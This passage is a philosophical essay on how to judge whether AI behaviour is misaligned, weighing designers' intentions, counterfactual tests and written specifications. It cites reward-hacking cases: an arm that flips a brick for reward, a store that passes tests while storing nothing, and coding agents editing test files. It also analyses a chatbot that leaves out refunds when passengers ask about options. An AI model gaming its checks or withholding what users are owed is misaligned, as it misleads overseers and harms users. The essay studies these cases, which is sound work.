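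One option is to judge the behaviour separately against each party's intentions. Suppose the airline tells its chatbot to offer vouchers and not to mention refunds unless a passenger asks for one. A passenger whose flight the airline has cancelled asks what her options are, and the chatbot offers her a voucher. The airline intended this, but the passenger was using the chatbot to find out all her options. An evaluator can report both facts, which is more accurate than just calling the behaviour "intended" or "unintended", but the AI company could not decide from that report alone whether to retrain the model.

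Another option is to give the parties layered authority. AI companies commonly let the firms that deploy their models adjust them within limits, and these firms let users make choices within narrower ones. On this view, the airline's instruction takes priority over the passenger's wishes as long as it stays within what the AI company allows. The fraudster's purpose does not count, because neither the company nor any firm that deploys the model allowed it. The arrangement resembles the chief lawyer's authority within a corporation, except that it rests on contracts and terms of use rather than a shared plan. Passengers may never have read the terms, and have certainly not adopted the airline's aims. Layered authority can explain why the airline's intention prevails when someone judges the chatbot, but it gives no reason to say that the passenger intended the result.

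Layered authority also cannot settle the voucher case without an answer to whether the AI company's rule against misleading people covers staying silent about refunds. An evaluator can ask the people who wrote the rule, if they had offers like this in mind. But if none of them considered such offers, everyone may agree that the decision belongs to the AI company and still not know what the company intended.

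## Cases the designers never considered

The people who wrote the AI company's rule against misleading anyone may never have thought about an airline that keeps quiet about refunds. In a more extreme example, Carlsmith thinks there may be no answer to whether a robot's designers intended it to react in a particular way to an asteroid impact, because asteroid impacts "weren't within the scope of their design intentions".

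His own definitions make such cases hard to ignore. He calls a system fully aligned if problems with its objectives never make it misbehave on any physically possible input. To show how much this covers, he imagines a nuclear bomb, a ten-kilometre asteroid and a bolt of lightning all hitting a bridge in Indiana at once. But he also defines misaligned behaviour as a kind of unintended behaviour. If the designers had no intentions about asteroids, nothing the robot does after an impact can go against them, so it passes that part of the test. This makes the test easier for a careless team that considers very few cases.

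Carlsmith also defines a weaker property, practical alignment, which covers only the inputs a system will actually receive. This excludes the bridge example but not the airline example, and a chatbot with millions of users will encounter cases every day that nobody considered.

### A game for the children

Intentions seem to cover some cases that nobody has thought about. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines that someone tells him to show the children a game, and he teaches them to gamble with dice. The person objects that he "didn't mean that sort of game". Wittgenstein asks whether the person must have thought of dice and ruled them out when he gave the instruction. Surely he need not have, yet his objection seems fair.

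The same person would probably be happy with snakes and ladders, so he isn't really objecting to dice. Even before anyone mentioned gambling, he cared about what the children learn, and that concern already rules out teaching them to play for money.

Suppose instead that the children bet with buttons. The person might have to think about this, and he might decide that buttons are fine. It would then be odd for him to claim he had meant to allow them all along. Similarly, Wittgenstein says that if someone else drew a sharp boundary around the concept of a game, he could not accept it as the one he had always had in mind, because he "did not want to draw one at all".

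An asteroid impact could raise both kinds of question. Suppose one lands near a warehouse where a robot stacks shelves. If the robot drives over an injured worker to reach the next pallet, it goes against its designers' intentions, even though they never thought about asteroids. Whether it should keep stacking shelves in a half-ruined building is more like the question about buttons.

### What fixes the answer to a new sum

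In 1982 the philosopher Saul Kripke drew a far more radical doubt from Wittgenstein's work. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, Kripke presented it as Wittgenstein's argument as it had struck him, so it is not clear how much of it Kripke himself accepted.

If a gear sticks in an adding machine and it gives the wrong total, we say that it has malfunctioned. But as Feser (2012) explains in *Kripke contra computationalism*, relative to some eccentric program that machine might be doing exactly what it should, and one whose gears turn freely might be malfunctioning. The machine's physical makeup doesn't determine which program is the right one. Kripke answers that a machine malfunctions only relative to the program its designer stipulated.

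This looks like good news for the intention standard, because it makes the designer's intention necessary for any talk of failure. The trouble is that the designer's mind is finite too. *A Critique of Kripke's Finitude Argument* sets out his example, in which someone works out 68 + 57 for the first time and gets 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, which Kripke calls quus:

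$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If all her earlier sums used numbers below 57, they fit both functions. The sceptic can then ask what makes 125 the answer she meant, rather than 5, since she had never thought about this sum before. She might say she was following a rule, such as counting out two heaps of marbles and then counting them together, but the sceptic can ask what she meant by "counting". The sceptic can make the same argument about a designer who intends the robot to keep the aisles clear, by suggesting that she meant "keep them clear, unless an asteroid has landed, in which case block them".

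Kripke's sceptical argument is risky for critics of the intention standard to rely on. If the sceptic is right, the argument undermines reward functions and written rules just as much, because their symbols have meaning only if someone means something by them. Kripke's solution is that we can say someone means addition if her answers agree with those of the people around her. This works for 68 + 57, where everyone says 125, but not for the robot in the ruined warehouse, because people have no shared answer about that case.

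Philosophers have argued mostly about what the point implies for minds and computers. *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules* (2012) treats it as a refutation of functionalism, the view that mental states are defined by the role they play in a system. *Kripke on functionalism and automata* replies that the standard account of how a physical system computes a function can avoid Kripke's charge of circularity. If the reply succeeds, we can tell which function a machine computes. In the case of the Lego arm, though, nobody doubted what the reward function computed, and the question was whether its designers wanted the result.

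So the sceptic's problem differs from the one about asteroids. People doubt that 68 + 57 has a right answer only after hearing the sceptic's argument, but they can doubt that the designers intended a particular reaction to an asteroid without any general theory of meaning.

### Aims that become definite later

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained how an aim can have gaps even if everyone understands the words that express it. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he discusses a rule that bans vehicles from a park. Its makers were thinking of cars, buses and motorcycles, and had decided that peace and quiet mattered more than letting these in. They had not considered whether a child could bring in an electric toy car.

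Hart says that rule-makers cannot foresee every combination of facts, and that partly for this reason their aims are not fully determinate. The rule-makers had never weighed the child's pleasure in the toy car against a little noise, so they had no intention about whether to allow it. On Hart's view, when they do weigh the two and decide, they make their original aim more definite rather than report what they had intended all along.

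Hart thought that some unforeseen cases are already settled. He points out that some outcomes, such as killing, matter so much that few circumstances would change our view of them. We can make a rule against killing without imagining all the ways people might kill, because the exceptions are few and fairly simple. This explains why the designers can already have an intention about the robot and the injured worker. A strong enough view about people gives them one, even if they have no view about asteroids.

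Designers can still settle open cases after they arise. A company that discovers its robots stacking shelves among the rubble can decide that they should stop, and train the next version accordingly. According to Shaw's *H. L. A. Hart's Lost Essay*, Hart described this sort of discretion in a 1956 essay as reasoned and constrained, somewhere between applying a definite rule and choosing arbitrarily. So the company might decide well or badly. But if Hart is right about aims, even an excellent decision creates an intention that only later robots can violate, and does not show that the earlier ones went against what the company intended.

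### Two questions to the same designers

Many judges would rather not say that they are making a new decision, and instead ask what the lawmakers would have intended if they had thought of the case. This is usually called counterfactual intention.

Elmer Palmer murdered his grandfather to get the property that the old man's will left him, and in 1889 New York's highest court had to rule on whether he could inherit it. Read literally, the statute on wills let him. The court held that he could not, in part because the legislators would certainly have excluded murderers if they had considered them. Canale and Tuzet, in *Legislative Intentions and Counterfactuals*, show that it is surprisingly hard to justify this claim. They recall that a dissenting judge, Gray, thought that taking away the inheritance would add to Palmer's punishment. Suppose, then, that someone had put two questions to the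 legislators:

- Should a murderer inherit from his victim?
- Should a court dealing with a will add to the punishment that the criminal law lays down?

Many of them would probably have said no to both questions. Palmer would not get the property under the first answer, but he would under the second.

In "The Forum of Principle" (1981), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a counterfactual intention depends on how one puts the question and on how abstractly one describes the lawmakers' original aim. The airline's chatbot illustrates both problems. Recall that a passenger whose flight the airline has cancelled asks about her options, and the chatbot follows the airline's instruction to offer a voucher and leave out refunds. Imagine asking the people who wrote the rule against misleading users either of these questions:

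- May the model hide a refund from a passenger who has asked what she can do?
- May a business tell the model which of its offers to bring up, as it would tell its own sales staff?

They could sincerely answer no to the first question and yes to the second, although both are about the same conversation and neither contains anything false. If an evaluator asks only one, the verdict depends on which one she happens to choose.

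Wittgenstein noticed that an odd question can easily create a meaning that was not there before. Someone who says his broom is in the corner would, if asked, deny that he was thinking specifically of the broomstick or the brush. Similarly, if the designers are asked whether they "meant to permit selective disclosure of remedies", they may give an answer, but it may reflect the wording of the question more than anything they had intended.

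A separate problem is that the designers' original aim can be described in more than one way. The chatbot did nothing wrong if they aimed to prevent false statements, but it did if they aimed to give people a true picture of their situation. They probably had both aims and saw no conflict between them. Canale and Tuzet give a legal example, the American constitution's guarantee of equal protection, whose framers believed that it was consistent with racial segregation. Judges who follow the framers' abstract aim of equality will strike segregation down, while judges who follow the framers' beliefs about how the guarantee applies will not.

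Dworkin preferred the abstract description. According to The New Republic's *Virtues and Verdicts*, he reasoned that the framers knew how to use language and presumably chose abstract words because they meant to state abstract principles. *Dworkin's "Originalism"* (2009) rejects this account of the framers' intentions as theoretically flawed. Canale and Tuzet mention a compromise proposed by the legal theorist José Juan Moreso, in which a detailed text calls for a precise intention and an abstract text leaves room for judgement in context. On that view, "do not mislead people" should get the broad reading. This is a sensible way to read a rule, but it doesn't show what the designers would have said about vouchers.

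Dworkin thought it better to ask what the legislature *should* have decided than what it *would* have decided. Canale and Tuzet reply that this only changes which legislature is meant. They distinguish the historical legislature that passed the law, an imaginary one that keeps the whole legal system coherent, and an imaginary one that avoids unjust or absurd results. In their view, the New York court appeared to speak for the historical legislature but really relied on the two imaginary ones. An evaluator can easily do the same by asking what "the designers" would have wanted and answering from her own sense of good design. Her verdict may well be right, but the intention standard refers to an actual intention, which only the historical designers can have had.

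### Rebuilding an intention after the harm

Evaluators usually ask what designers would have intended after something has gone wrong, and Großmann thinks this undermines the inquiry. Nobody can observe an intention directly, and the word can refer to an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or an outcome the designers would have endorsed. After a harmful result, evaluators can easily find one of these that the result conflicts with. So unless the intention was established independently of the outcome, people can call almost any harm "unintended". Misalignment then becomes an explanation for every failure, and no evidence could count against it.

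Großmann's main example is an AI system that invents the Transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. Judged by the intentions and knowledge of the time, the system could reasonably count as aligned. If Transformers later contribute to severe harm to society, anyone who judges by results must say that the system was misaligned, although nothing about it has changed. Judging by results also has no natural cutoff date. If Transformers went on to prevent an even greater harm, the verdict might have to change back.

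In another of Großmann's examples, an AI system helps a pharmaceutical company optimise a protein interaction for a treatment, which seems harmless. Later it turns out that a pathogen relies on a closely related interaction, so the same capability could help someone do harm. The pathogen may have emerged after the system did its work, or it may already have existed in the wild unnoticed. Either way, nobody at the company could have had an intention about it.

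Großmann's remedy is to judge systems against intentions or other targets fixed before the outcome, as negligence law judges people by what they could have known when they acted. There is good evidence that hindsight distorts such judgements. In a 1995 experiment that Großmann cites, Kamin and Rachlinski asked people about a city's decision not to pay for extra precautions against a flood. Three-quarters of those who judged in advance thought a flood was too unlikely to justify the precautions, while a majority of those who heard that a flood had happened found the same decision negligent. A procedure meant to correct for hindsight made no significant difference. An evaluator therefore can't just resolve to ignore the outcome. It would be safer for people who do not know the outcome to judge the behaviour.

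But negligence law only partly supports Großmann's demand that the target be fixed beforehand. It limits the facts that a court may hold against someone to those that were knowable, but it does not fix in advance what the person had to do about them. Hart uses negligence as an example of a partly open standard. Everyone knows that drivers should stop, look and listen where there is traffic, but nobody can say beforehand what reasonable care requires in every situation. People may learn what the standard required of them only from a court, after the fact.

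Designers can meet that demand for a case nobody considered if a general aim already settles it, as it does for the robot and the injured worker. They can also adopt a policy for everything they have missed. Carlsmith imagines systems that shut down in a controlled way, or ask people for guidance, when they receive an input their designers did not intend them to operate on. A team can intend this before anyone has thought of asteroids, and a robot that carries on regardless clearly goes against the team's intentions.

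Such a policy works only if the system can tell when a situation is unfamiliar. The ruined warehouse is easy to recognise as unfamiliar, but the passenger's question about her cancelled flight looks like any other. Stopping can also do harm, as when the robot is holding up a beam. Designers who tried to avoid these problems by settling every detail early would be deciding questions "in advance, but also in the dark", a mistake that Hart calls formalism.

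Some cases will therefore remain in which the designers had set no target beforehand. Under Großmann's rule, an evaluator should not call the system misaligned in those cases, however bad the result. That seems to me the right verdict on the system, though people harmed by it could fairly complain that its designers should have considered the case.

### Behaviour that would be unwanted

For cases like the asteroid, Carlsmith suggests replacing "unintended" with "unwanted" or "would be unwanted". The designers never formed an intention about the impact, but they would have had preferences about the robot's reaction if someone had asked. Under the new wording, the robot's behaviour doesn't count as acceptable merely because its designers overlooked something.

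He avoids "unwanted" as a general term because it covers too much, and "would be unwanted" covers even more. After the asteroid hits, the designers would want the robot to lift a two-tonne beam off a trapped worker, which it is not strong enough to do. They would also want it not to lead people along a passage whose roof then collapses, even if nothing suggested that the roof was weak. The robot's objectives are not at fault in either case.

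We could narrow the question to whether the designers would have wanted the robot to act differently, given what it could do and know. This removes both examples but still counts too much as unintended. Suppose the robot could have stopped stacking shelves and carried blankets to the survivors. Its designers would surely have preferred that, but a shelf-stacking robot isn't malfunctioning when it fails to do so. To exclude such missed opportunities, we have to ask whether the designers would have meant to rule the behaviour out. "Would be unwanted" then becomes a counterfactual intention again, with all the problems that Dworkin raised.

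How designers would judge a case they never considered depends on who the designers are, what they are asked, and what information they have. The phrase "would be unwanted" leaves all three open. If the designers are assumed to know everything that happened afterwards, Großmann's hindsight objection applies in full. If they can be asked any question, the evaluator can choose one that gives the verdict she wants. The designers can also change. Großmann points out that AI systems may shift the values by which people later judge them, for example if long exposure makes people more willing to let machines act on their own. Designers interviewed after five years of working with a system might approve of something they would have forbidden at the start.

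### What the designers were already disposed to say

One way to fix $D$ and $k$ is to use the designers as they were before the system acted, with what they knew then. Just as a glass is fragile before anyone drops it, the designers may have been disposed to reject a certain reaction to an asteroid even though nobody had asked them about it. That disposition would be a fact about them that existed before the outcome, so it would meet Großmann's demand.

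Kripke had two objections to the idea that such dispositions determine what a person means. First, the dispositions don't cover every case, since nobody is disposed to give any answer to a sum so long that she would die before reaching the end. Second, they include dispositions to make mistakes. A person who regularly forgets to carry a digit is disposed to give wrong totals, but she still means addition, so what she would say can differ from what she ought to say given what she means.

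The first objection matters little here. If a case is so complicated that the designers would have no response to it, an evaluator can reasonably conclude that they had no intention about it.

The objection about mistakes is more serious, and it applies even to the Lego arm. Suppose someone had asked its designers, before training, whether the arm should earn a reward whenever the red brick's bottom face is high off the table. They would presumably have said yes, because that was roughly the reward they wrote. Asked whether the arm should turn the brick upside down and leave it there, they would have said no. They had both dispositions at the same time, and flipping the brick fits only the first.

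Still, the designers' second answer is more trustworthy, because their first depended on not realising what the question covered. If they had learned that a high bottom face could mean an upside-down brick, they would have withdrawn their approval of the reward rather than decided that they wanted upside-down bricks. So dispositions are useful evidence, but only if the questions make clear what the system did.

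### Better-informed designers

If telling the designers one relevant fact helps, perhaps one should tell them everything. In a famous 2004 proposal of this kind, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, suggested that a superintelligent system should act on humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*. This is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, as far as their wishes would then agree.

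A simple example from Yudkowsky makes the idea attractive. You want a diamond and choose box A because you think the diamond is in it, but it is actually in box B. In an obvious sense you want box B, and a helpful friend would give it to you. The proposal is about humanity, not a design team, but one could idealise designers in the same way and ask what they would have intended about the asteroid if they had known everything.

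Yudkowsky recognised that an extrapolated wish can be close to or far from what the person would accept now. The diamond case is close, since a moment's explanation would be enough for the person to accept the extrapolated wish. Suppose, though, that after years of study and reflection the warehouse robot's designers would conclude that nobody should automate warehouses. Then every pallet the robot stacks goes against their idealised intention. That might be a good reason to close the warehouse, but it would be absurd to call the robot's work a goal-satisfaction failure.

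The philosopher David Sobel raised a deeper difficulty in 1994, when he criticised theories that equate what is good for you with what you would want for yourself if you were fully informed. To compare the lives open to you, your informed self would have to know what living each one is like. Sobel doubted that one mind could hold all this knowledge together, because some experiences depend on not having had others. For example, you cannot appreciate a sheltered life as the people living it do if you vividly remember a hundred other lives. Learning about the lives one after another doesn't solve the problem, because your reaction to each may depend on what came before it.

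Designers don't need to live other lives to judge a robot, so this objection has less force against idealised designers than against Sobel's original target. But the order in which they learn things could matter for them too. A team that hears first about survivors rescued by robots and then about survivors injured by them may reach a different view from a team that hears the same stories in the reverse order. The idea of full information doesn't determine which order is correct.

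Assuming that the designers are fully informed also reintroduces hindsight. In Großmann's first example, the people who built a system in 2000 would, if fully informed, know about every later use of the Transformer. Asking what they would have intended then amounts to judging the system by its results.

### Answers that survive rewording

Canale and Tuzet defend counterfactual intentions, but under strict conditions. They start from the philosopher David Lewis's account of statements such as "If kangaroos had no tails, they would topple over". On his account, this statement is true if kangaroos topple over in situations where they have no tails but everything else is as much like reality as possible.

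Often several hypothetical situations are equally close to the real one, meaning equally similar to it in the respects that matter. If the composers Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots, Bizet might have been Italian or Verdi French, and neither possibility is closer than the other. Canale and Tuzet therefore accept a claim about what a legislature would have decided only if it decides the same way in *all* the closest situations in which it considers the case. If it does not, they conclude only that the claim cannot justify a decision, not that it is false.

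For AI systems, this suggests a stability test. An evaluator collects a set $Q$ of fair questions about the behaviour and a set $K$ of slightly different bodies of information that the designers could have had before it occurred. The behaviour goes against their counterfactual intention if

$$R(D, q, k) = \text{reject} \quad \text{for every } q \in Q \text{ and } k \in K.$$

If the designers would accept the behaviour in every circumstance considered, it fits their intention. If their answer would change with the circumstances, they had no definite intention about it. This test is like checking a vague goal against each of its admissible readings, but it varies the circumstances in which the designers answer instead of the meaning of the goal.

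The Lego case shows why the questions in $Q$ have to be fair. If $Q$ included the question about the height of the bottom face, the designers would approve the behaviour under one wording and reject it under another, so even this clear failure would count as undetermined. A fair question must describe what the system did well enough that a designer who later saw a recording would not be surprised. We can also exclude leading questions. "May the model hide a refund?" and "May a business choose which offers to mention?" both leave out something that matters. A fairer question would describe the whole conversation, including the airline's instruction and the passenger's request.

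For the cases in this section, questions of that sort might get the following answers, which are guesses about what reasonable designers would say.

| Behaviour | Likely answers | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The arm flips the brick | Reject, however one words the question | Against their intention |
| The robot drives over an injured worker after the impact | Reject, however large the asteroid | Against their intention |
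| The robot shuts down safely and calls for help | Accept in nearly every version | Probably fits their intention |
| The robot goes on stacking shelves in the ruins | Vary with small details about the damage | Undetermined |
| The chatbot offers a voucher and leaves out refunds | Vary with the order in which they hear the two sides | Undetermined |

The test has a weakness in $K$, because a small piece of information can rightly change someone's mind. The designers might accept the chatbot's silence until they learn that the law entitles the passenger to her money back. Their change of answer hardly shows that they had no intention. They may have had a definite one, that the model should not talk people out of what they are owed, without knowing that it applied. The evaluator should therefore give the designers the facts about the case that they themselves would call relevant and that someone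 could have known at the time, and then vary the rest. This excludes the pathogen that nobody could have known about. Deciding what counts as relevant leaves some room for abuse, but much less than letting the evaluator choose a single question after seeing the harm.

Evaluators can also run part of the test on real people. They could describe the voucher conversation separately to each person who wrote the rule, varying the wording and order, without saying whether anyone complained. If nearly all of them rejected the chatbot's behaviour, that would be good evidence that the rule already covered silence about refunds, even though none of them had thought of it. If one person's answers changed with the wording, or the group split, the company would have to decide what it wants the chatbot to say from now on, and would have no grounds for claiming that the earlier conversations went against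 its intentions.

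## Written specifications, functions and harms as alternatives to intentions

If the chatbot's makers settle the question about refunds and write down their answer, evaluators can compare later conversations with the text without asking what anyone intended. They could also avoid asking about intentions by considering what the chatbot is for or whether it treated the passenger badly.

### A text that decides what is correct

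The philosopher Raymond Turner defended the appeal to texts in 2011. On the account of his view in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science*, a specification is a definition that people have put in charge of a device, and it provides the criterion for whether the device works. If Turner's computer does not meet its specification, he expects the manufacturer to supply one that does, not to send him a revised specification. (He means a text that someone adopts as the standard, which is narrower than everything designers give a system to convey its goal. Partridge and Galton (1995), in *The Specification of 'Specification'*, found no agreed meaning of the word in computing that survives close scrutiny.)

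Without a written specification, an evaluator might look for the standard in the device itself or in the designer's mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives objections to both. If a device's function is whatever it does, it can never malfunction. If the function exists only in the designer's mind, it is unclear how that function constrains the device. Kripke's sceptic can question what a specification means as easily as what a designer intended, but two people can at least read the same specification.

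Turner (2020), in *Computational Intention*, works through a small example. The greatest common divisor of two numbers is the largest number that divides both, so for 18 and 12 it is 6. Let Gcd(*x*, *y*, *z*) mean that *z* is the greatest common divisor of *x* and *y*, and let P(*x*, *y*, *z*) mean that the program, given *x* and *y*, outputs *z*. The program is correct if

$$\forall x\,\forall y\,\forall z\;\big(P(x,y,z) \rightarrow \mathrm{Gcd}(x,y,z)\big).$$

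In other words, the program's output must be the greatest common divisor of its inputs. This requirement determines the correct output for infinitely many inputs that nobody has considered, which no interview with the programmer could do.

By itself, though, the definition is only mathematics. Someone who found the program could use the same definition as a theory of what it computes, and would drop the theory if the program gave a different answer. For Turner, whether a definition is a theory or a specification depends on what people intend it to do. An evaluator who judges a system by a text therefore still relies on an intention, though only the modest one that someone meant the text to govern that system. Evidence of that is usually easy to find in a contract or a public announcement.

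Developers also have to find out what people want before they can write the specification. Turner describes this stage as building a theory of the client's demands, perhaps from interviews and focus groups, and revising it until it is stable. The developers then start to treat the theory as the standard, and it has "hardened into a rule", a phrase Turner takes from Wittgenstein.

Any mistake in the theory then becomes part of the standard. The key-value store that stored nothing was correct by its recorded requirements, because it met all of them. A written specification can expose a goal-satisfaction failure only if it differs from whatever the system satisfied. The Lego researchers, for example, rewarded height but used a virtual box to judge a stack.

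Even the formula for greatest common divisors has a loophole. A program that runs forever satisfies it, because a program that never outputs anything never outputs a wrong answer. Computer scientists know this problem well and add a requirement that the program must finish. But nothing in the formula shows that this requirement is missing, and people notice the omission by thinking about why anyone would want the program.

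Hill, in *Gaming the System*, describes the general pattern. The rules of some selection process, such as a club's membership criteria, admit a set of cases *M*, while the people who wrote them want a vaguely defined set *G*. Someone games the system by constructing a case *X* such that

$$X \in M \quad \text{but} \quad X \notin G.$$

Hill offers the worrying hypothesis that people can always construct such an *X*, however much the designers refine the rules. This is probably too strong, since a requirement to finish closes the loophole in the formula. But the definition needs *G*, because without the designers' intention, *X* is just another case that the rules allow.

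Some rules name forbidden acts instead of referring to *G*. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, counted a coding agent as reward hacking if it edited the test files or supplied canned answers, even if its solution was correct. An evaluator can apply this rule without asking what anyone wanted. It may also help the agents, since a written policy against these acts reduced hacking from 23.6% of runs to 9.7% on problems with faulty tests. But such a rule misses any act it doesn't name, and this one would probably miss the key-value store, which calculated its values and left the tests unchanged.

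### Purpose as the law reads it

Lawyers often have to establish what a product is for without relying on its maker's word. Article 3(12) of the EU AI Act defines an AI system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, as specified in the instructions for use, the sales and promotional material, and the technical documentation. A provider who has advertised a system for screening job applicants cannot avoid this definition by claiming that she privately intended a different use.

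Under the American medical-device rule 21 CFR 801.4, a device's intended uses depend on the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for its labelling. Regulators may infer this intent from labels, advertisements, what sales staff say, the device's design and the circumstances in which the firm distributes it. If an app's label promises general wellness but its sales staff tell clinics that it diagnoses depression, regulators can treat diagnosis as an intended use despite the label. A firm does not count as intending an unapproved use of its approved device solely because it knows that doctors use the device that way. This limit resembles the distinction between foreseeing and intending.

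Both devices keep the idea of intention but change what counts as evidence for it. This is an improvement because outsiders can check claims about what a company intended, and most of the evidence exists before anything goes wrong. It also partly solves the problem of a system having many makers, since the law names a provider or a responsible firm, and what individual engineers thought doesn't matter.

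These rules classify uses of a product, but an evaluator usually needs to judge a particular behaviour. If the airline's documents describe the chatbot as a tool for helping passengers after a cancellation, an evaluator still cannot tell whether the chatbot may stay silent about refunds. Under the European definition, the provider also writes all the evidence, so it has a reason to describe the purpose narrowly. The Act partly compensates by making providers of high-risk systems consider reasonably foreseeable misuse as well. The stated purpose of a general-purpose language model may exclude very little, because its makers sell it for almost anything.

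### Letter and spirit

AI companies have begun to publish long documents about how their models should behave, which are much closer to what an evaluator needs. In the "Respect the letter and spirit of instructions" section of its Model Spec, OpenAI asks its models to consider an instruction's purpose and context as well as its wording, and to behave like a conscientious employee who may politely push back. When instructions conflict, OpenAI's take priority over those of the businesses that use the model, and the businesses' take priority over their users'. OpenAI also tells the model not to fill gaps with goals of its own that nobody's instructions state or imply.

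Anthropic acknowledges that the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026 leaves many questions open. Where the text needs interpreting, Anthropic wants Claude to choose the reading that makes the document most coherent, judged by its wording, Anthropic's explanations and views about particular cases, and Claude's understanding of Anthropic's broader intentions.

An evaluator who uses either document to avoid relying on intentions therefore has to return to them wherever the wording doesn't settle the case. The documents are still worth using, partly because Anthropic's published explanations are evidence that an executive who announces a new intention after an accident has to reconcile it with. The wording also settles a great deal of behaviour, although evaluators would have to measure how much.

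### Measuring how much the text leaves open

In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) reworded 56 rules from Anthropic's 2023 constitution as requirements, such as "Your response must minimize overall threats to humanity". They then asked five language models whether chatbot responses in real conversations from WildChat, a public collection, complied with each rule. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations.

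This sounds worse than it is. If each of five judges independently gave a rule's usual answer 85% of the time, they would fail to be unanimous in

$$1 - 0.85^5 - 0.15^5 \approx 56\%$$

of cases. So a rule can be among the 20 while the judges mostly agree about it. But on two rules they disagreed in more than 85% of conversations, and five judges tossing coins would disagree in only about 94%. One of these rules requires a response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit". It is hard to say whether a correct answer to a question about, say, spreadsheets does that, and the rule gives no hint about whether it applies to spreadsheets at all.

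He and his colleagues then tried two remedies borrowed from law. One was to tell all the judges how to interpret the rules, for instance narrowly by their wording or broadly by their purpose. They tested this on 5,000 conversations, using the five rules the judges had disagreed about most. On all five, judges without guidance were the least consistent or close to it, though some kinds of guidance helped much more than others.

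The other remedy was to rewrite the rule. Here a single model judged each conversation 12 times, with a different method of interpretation each time, and the researchers measured disagreement by the entropy of the verdicts,

$$D(s) = -\sum_{y} P(y)\log_2 P(y),$$

where *P*(*y*) is the share of interpreters who reach verdict *y* about conversation *s*. Unanimity gives 0, an even split gives 1, and a split of eleven to one gives about 0.41. A second model proposed new wordings, and the researchers kept those that reduced disagreement. The rule about threats to humanity had an average entropy of 0.413. With the wording "must prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity", this fell to 0.033.

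Another revision by He and colleagues shows that this procedure can lose part of a rule's meaning. The original rule required a response to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty, while the new version only forbids promoting or condoning them. Entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027, and most of the seven people who compared the versions saw no substantial change in meaning. But a response that gives a soup recipe satisfies the new rule and arguably breaks the old one, because it does nothing to oppose torture. The new rule is almost certainly closer to what Anthropic wanted, but judging that requires knowing something about what Anthropic wanted, since low entropy shows only that the interpreters agree. He and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not guarantee a match with the rule-maker's intent.

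In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for gaps in model specifications by having language models write requests in which two values conflict. They sampled 150,000 pairs of values from a list of 3,307 that Claude models express in everyday use. In one request, a manager wants a paragraph assuring the board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs. Twelve models from four companies answered more than 300,000 such requests, and the researchers scored how strongly each answer favoured each value.

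They then checked the answers of five OpenAI models against the April 2025 Model Spec. Three other judges, Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, read the whole Spec and voted on each answer. The results below cover 1,000 random requests and 1,000 on which the OpenAI models gave very different answers.

| Majority verdict of the judges | Random requests | Requests that divided the OpenAI models |
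|---|---|---|
| All five answers comply | 76.1% | 17.9% |
| At least one answer is non-compliant or ambiguous | 23.9% | 82.1% |
| All five answers are non-compliant or ambiguous | 1.1% | 5.1% |

If five very different answers to a request all break a written specification, there may be no way to comply with it. Zhang and colleagues describe a request where providing the information would break the safety rules but refusing would break the instruction to assume the user's best intentions. A specification can also be too permissive to distinguish good answers from poor ones. When a user who felt unsafe asked how to build a weapon from household items, every model refused. All the refusals passed, although some suggested safer forms of self-defence and others offered nothing.

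The judges disagreed with one another too. Over 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% as problematic, o3 flagged 35.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5%. Pairs of judges agreed about 72% of the time on average. Judges who flagged 40% of answers at random would agree 0.4² + 0.6² = 52% of the time, so the real judges covered

$$\frac{0.72 - 0.52}{1 - 0.52} \approx 0.42$$

of the distance between chance and perfect agreement. This is the figure that Zhang and colleagues report as Fleiss' kappa, and statisticians usually call it moderate.

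One of the disputed answers closely resembles the airline's voucher offer. A model wrote a home-school science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, as a parent had asked. o3 judged this compliant because the curriculum contained no falsehoods. Claude 4 Sonnet judged that leaving out well-established science broke the rules on factual accuracy. Appealing to the spirit of the rules did not produce agreement either. When a user asked a model to retell, in slang and emojis, her great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust, the model declined. Gemini 2.5 Pro cited the section on letter and spirit to justify the refusal. Claude 4 Sonnet judged that the refusal broke the rules, because users may ask a model to transform their own material.

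These numbers don't measure how often the text leaves open what to do in ordinary conversations, because the researchers designed the requests to be difficult. The judges were also language models, and people who had helped to write the document might have agreed more. Both companies have since revised their documents. Even so, the judges found all five answers compliant for three-quarters of the random requests, each of which involved a conflict between two values. A written text seems to settle a lot, but it seems to leave open much the same questions about silence and omission as designers' intentions do.

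### Why nobody writes down the vase

A longer document would help, but it would probably never be complete. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who led the work on inverse reward design, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield compared reward functions to contracts. Economists have long held that real contracts are incomplete because the parties cannot foresee everything that might happen, agreeing on terms for everything they can foresee would cost too much, and some of what they care about cannot be described in a way that a court could check.

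Their example is a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes and finds a vase in its path. The reward doesn't cover vases, so the robot knocks it over. A human worker whose contract also didn't mention vases would walk around it, because she knows that her employer, the law and most other people would treat protecting the vase as part of the job. Incomplete contracts work because a society's norms and institutions fill in the missing terms. A robot with only a reward function has no similar way to fill in what the reward leaves out.

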